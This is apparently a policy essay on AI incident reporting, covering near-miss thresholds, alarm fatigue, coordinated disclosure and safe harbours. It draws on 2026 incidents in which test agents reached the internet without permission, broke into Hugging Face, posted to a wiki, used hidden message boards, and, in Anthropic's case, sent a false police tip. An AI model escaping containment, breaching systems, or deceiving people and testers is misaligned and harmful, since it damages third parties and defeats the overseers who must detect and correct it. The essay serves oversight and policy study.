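People affected by an incident often can't recognise it as one. Hugging Face had AI-based monitoring and used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The wiki's moderator and the Philadelphia police saw the agents' messages but took them for spam. Only Anthropic, the developer, had the transcript, so only it could easily have connected the false tip to a test.

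Within a week of the wiki report, volunteers who now knew what to look for had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents on some newly found sites seemed to be OpenAI's. Much of this evidence is weaker than the evidence for DseWiki. Many of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually could not tell from the posts which company was running the agents. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

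Searches like these can find only what agents leave in public, and they reveal little about developers that have disclosed nothing. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have announced that their models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed incidents of unauthorised access. The others may have better controls or may not have searched their records.

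## Would a lower reporting threshold give earlier warning?

Earlier warnings will have to come mostly from developers, but most current laws require them to report only after serious harm. GovAI and OpenAI have both asked lawmakers to extend reporting to events before that point, though OpenAI would include far fewer of them. A lower threshold could have produced a useful warning before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also bring in many reports of harmless events, and companies that fear the consequences of reporting could test less.

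### What the proposals would change

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU.

| Recommendation | How it might have helped in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Officials could have heard about OpenAI's agents before they attacked anyone |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The EU's rules would clearly apply to unreleased models |
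| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would not have needed OpenAI's invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face could have identified its attacker sooner |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators would know which records to expect |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies would have had less to fear from reporting |
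| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have looked for secret message boards in their own tests |

Only the recommendations on near misses and unreleased models change what a developer must report. The rest are mostly about what happens after a report, because reporting is of little use if nobody can reconstruct the event or make the developer fix the cause.

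OpenAI's request is narrower. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face breach, but not the wiki posts, because anyone could edit the wiki, or the false police tip, because Anthropic's model sent it through a public form. When OpenAI made its request, some of its staff apparently already knew about the wiki posts, which outsiders revealed two weeks later.

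OpenAI's request goes further than reporting in its emphasis on monitoring, which *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes. Monitoring matters because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. One expert in the article said the change might also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors could struggle to pay for such controls. OpenAI says stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". California could limit the burden by applying the new duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold SB 53 already uses.

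State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, originally wanted a broader law, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53. Wiener now calls that choice a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, focuses more on how California uses its existing law. Its November report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. The report recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and describes how that information is sorted as one of the decisions that will shape the law for years. Some of the contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in this question, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the reports.

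### Why a report can come before action

Under the alarm rule, the probability at which to act depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with the harm that acting would prevent. A needless halt can delay a company's work by months, while a needless report takes some staff time. A report also prevents less harm than a halt, since the recipient still has to act on it.

Suppose a company would halt work on a model at a 33% chance of danger, because it considers a missed danger twice as bad as a needless halt. If a needless report does a hundredth as much harm as a needless halt, and a report prevents a tenth as much harm as a halt, then failing to report a real danger is 20 times as bad as reporting needlessly. The company should then report once the chance of danger reaches 4.8%. But if the recipient would do nothing with the report, it prevents no harm, and no probability of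 danger is high enough to justify even a small downside.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the same idea to a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work. The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computation by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a "significant buffer" between abilities that staff must report and those that would stop work, so that leaders have time to prepare.

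Google's policy instead sets a higher threshold for reporting than for acting. The company must act when a model reaches a critical level, but it aims to tell a government only if its safeguards leave a material risk. Officials might therefore hear nothing about models that came close to the reporting threshold.

Near misses are also much more common than disasters. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examine reporting systems in nine American industries and cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is similar to the one in hospitals, a law that requires reports only after death or injury gives officials very few cases to learn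 from. Hoefer adds that a collection of near misses can show which failures keep almost happening, and not just what went wrong in one accident.

The events of 2026 suggest roughly how much warning a lower threshold would give. Around late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. If the law had required a report within 72 hours, officials could have known by 29 May, 43 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline like California's, they could have known by 10 June, a month before the attack. This assumes that the team would have recognised the event as reportable, which is doubtful given that nobody explained its importance to OpenAI's leaders.

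Officials would also have needed a way to act on the warning. They could have asked OpenAI to cut its tests off from the internet, or told companies like Hugging Face what to look for. A report filed for an annual summary would not have led to either step. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a faster channel, the CRITIC system that the US government set up for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, without changing which officials received them.

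A lower threshold does less for an event that nobody notices, like the false police tip that Anthropic took about ten weeks to find.

### More reports, or more warnings?

The earlier invented example had 1,000 models, of which 50 were dangerous. A test flagged 135 models, including 40 of the dangerous ones. Suppose the government lowers the score at which developers must report, so that the test now flags 48 of the dangerous models and 285 of the 950 safe ones. Officials receive reports on eight more dangerous models, but the total number of reports rises from 135 to 333, with about 24 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model.

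This could leave officials worse off, depending on how they choose which reports to investigate. If they have enough staff to investigate only 135 reports and pick them at random, they will investigate about 19 dangerous models, fewer than half as many as before. If they start with the highest scores, they will still investigate the original 40, and will have the other reports on file if something changes.

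NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks developers to score the severity of incidents and near misses, which would help sort them. But a company that scores its own incidents may be tempted to score them low, so an agency would need to check a sample. Another way to keep the work manageable, which Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents, is for the company to send a short report soon after discovery and add the details later. Officials can then decide quickly whether to respond, and engineers have time to find out what happened.

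Too many false alarms can also lead people to stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. American tornado warnings are useful for studying it because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer warning times. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if doing so meant more false alarms.

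JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported less worrying results in 2019 from four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take protective action. People also overestimated the warnings' accuracy, which may be why the false alarms had not put them off. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, but could not observe why people had failed to shelter.

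Responding to a near-miss report is much less demanding than responding to a tornado warning, since a few officials read a file and nobody has to take shelter. The casualty study is therefore a better guide to public warnings about AI than to confidential reports, and it gives officials a reason to pass on only some of what they receive. It may also apply to a developer's on-call staff, such as the OpenAI responders who let a hacking test continue after an alert in June.

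Alarm fatigue is also harder to correct in AI than in tornado warnings. People usually know within the hour whether a tornado came, but officials who receive a report that a model might help make a weapon could wait years without learning whether the alarm was false.

### Warning defenders without helping attackers

A detailed report about a dangerous ability could help an attacker who obtained the report. Computer security researchers face the same problem when they find a flaw in software. Under a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing.

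*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts the practice to AI abilities that could help either attackers or defenders. A "finder", such as a developer whose test gave a worrying result, sends the evidence to a "coordinator". The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", who analyse the threat further and respond. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture.

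*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, an IAPS policy memo based on the proposal, names the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the coordinator. Congress would require developers of advanced models to send the bureau the results of their dual-use evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the full memo, warned that no part of the government was clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI threat, so defenders could run out of time to prepare.

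The memo's proposal would greatly change the reporting of capability results. The hypothetical model that scored 68% on laboratory questions caused no reportable incident under any of the state laws. Under the proposal, its developer would send the score and the ambiguous novice trial results to the coordinator. The coordinator might then ask sellers of synthetic DNA to check certain orders more carefully, without telling them which questions the model had answered. The public could learn that the model had reached an alert threshold and that officials were examining it. This approach, called graded disclosure, gives each recipient only the detail they need to act, which addresses much of the worry about hazardous information.

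Publishing a software flaw does little harm once the company has fixed it and its customers have installed the fix, but there is often no such moment for an AI ability, since other developers may soon build models that have it too. Wei and Heim similarly point out that AI safety incidents are a matter of probability and harder to fix in the model than an ordinary security flaw. The coordinator would therefore have to decide when to publish without a repair date to guide it.

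Developers already share some warnings with each other. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers software flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. The companies have therefore accepted that an ability can justify a private warning before anything goes wrong. It is unclear how they use the agreement, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular result prompted a warning.

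### Protecting people who report

Lawyers have good reason to worry about candid reports. Hoefer points out that a useful report may include what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Someone suing the company would want to prove those things. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will have made other companies more aware of this risk.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people or companies from certain penalties if they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For voluntary systems, it suggests that companies pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

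The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US government set up in 1975 to let people in the industry report hazards and close calls in confidence. The aviation regulator, the FAA, had NASA run it because NASA has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, and according to Wei and Heim it has produced safety information not available elsewhere. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions. It doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented, because there was no comparison group of airlines without the system.

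The railways show that copying these rules is not enough. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. A pilot's report can be hard to pick out from two million others, but there are few frontier developers. A report that hundreds of agents had attacked a large model-hosting site would identify the company. A safe harbour for developers would have to protect them by limiting who can read a report and how it can be used.

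A lower threshold might work better for individual employees. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May could have sent NASA's equivalent a short note without first persuading a manager or a lawyer that the law required it. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has violated SB 53. An engineer who has seen some odd messages may not have reasonable cause to believe either.

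Wei and Heim found that one system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the threat of a fine discourages candour. They suggest using separate systems. AI developers could report serious harm to a regulator and near misses to a body that cannot fine them. NIST is a plausible choice for near misses because it sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. The October guidance already gives developers a channel for sending near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. Illinois, by contrast, sends incident reports to the attorney general, who enforces its law.

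A safe harbour should not let a company escape responsibility by confessing. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. A victim could then still sue using evidence from other sources, but not the report itself. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection from companies that report late or leave out important facts. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI companies would need before they reported more.

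The protection also has to last. An American law protects companies from liability when they share data about cyberthreats, but a stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035. Until Congress acts, a company considering a sharing arrangement can't be sure it will be protected after 11 December.

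### Would companies disclose anyway?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument that companies will publish most results even if no law requires it. Suppose every company has tested its model and given it a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Outsiders know the scores exist, and a company can publish its own truthfully at no cost.

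If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each model has the average score of 0.5. Every company with a score above 0.5 will therefore publish. The average among the silent companies is now 0.25, so companies above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish, so outsiders are right to read silence as bad news.

A small cost of disclosure stops the process early. Let c be the cost of publishing and t the score below which companies stay silent. Outsiders treat a silent company as having the average score of the silent group, which is t/2. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so:

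t − c = t/2

t = 2c

If publishing costs 0.1, companies with scores below 0.2 stay silent. They are only a fifth of the companies, but they have the worst scores, which are the most important ones for early warning. At a cost of 0.25, half of the companies stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody publishes.

Outsiders also often don't know whether an AI company has a result to publish. Suppose only 75 of 100 companies have run the test, publishing is free, and a company that hasn't run the test can't prove it. The 25 companies with scores below one third will now stay silent, even though they could publish for free. Their average score is one sixth, but outsiders can't tell them from the 25 untested companies, whose average is one half. The silent group therefore averages one third, so a company with a worse score than that does better by staying silent.

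Since the summer of 2026, outsiders have been unable to tell whether the developers that disclosed no break-ins found none, hid some or never searched their records, so they can't conclude much from the lack of disclosure.

The theory also assumes that whatever a company publishes is true and complete. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* how limited access undermines this assumption. Outside evaluators often have only days to test a model and no access to its internal workings, so they can miss dangerous abilities. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With stable access to the same model, evaluators could repeat a company's tests, which would make it harder for the company to publish only its most flattering results.

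Even if everyone could check the results, they would not agree on which ones were bad. A high hacking score may worry a regulator and impress an investor. A company may therefore be more willing to publish evidence that its model is powerful than evidence that the model deceived its testers. The pressure to publish comes from people whose opinion affects the company's income. Most of the people an AI-assisted attack would hurt are not its customers, so the company loses little if they correctly infer from its silence that the results were bad.

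### The incentive to test less

A legal duty to report would make it harder to hide results, but it could also discourage companies from testing. A company that may withhold bad results can gain from a test by publishing only a good score. If it has to publish every score, the test is as likely to hurt its reputation as to help. In the example above, an untested company that outsiders rate at 0.5 can expect to score 0.5 on average, so it would pay for the test and, on average, gain nothing.

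No one has shown that an AI developer has cut back its testing for this reason. But companies in other industries have exploited gaps in what they must report. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to unclear rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed and giving investigators misleading answers. One later recalled its cars for the faults the investigators had identified. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

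Evidence from data breach laws also suggests that compulsory reporting can improve behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having anything to report. An AI developer could likewise fix its test environments, but it could also stop looking for behaviour it would have to report. A developer can avoid learning how its agents behave more easily than a customer can fail to notice money missing from a bank account.

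A company can avoid a bad result by choosing not to look for one. Lawmakers can address this by requiring testing and monitoring as well as reports, as OpenAI's request to California would do for one kind of conduct. If the law set a minimum amount of testing, a company could not skip it, though it might still choose easy tests. Companies could also use a confidential near-miss channel to report the results that SB 53's exemption for deception tests keeps out of incident reports, and those results would not be treated as violations.

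In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also note that a developer that publishes a model's weights may never see what other people's copies do. No reporting threshold for developers, however low, would reveal incidents the developer never sees, so they also want reports from businesses that build on the models.

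Taking reports from more sources would also catch problems that a developer missed or preferred not to find. The FAA gets reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife from at least 11 systems, and one study estimated that 91% of these collisions are reported to it. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. The October federal guidance asks AI developers to set up ways for affected outsiders to contact them. These will help only people who, unlike the wiki's moderator and the Philadelphia police, realise that an AI agent was involved and can tell whose it was.
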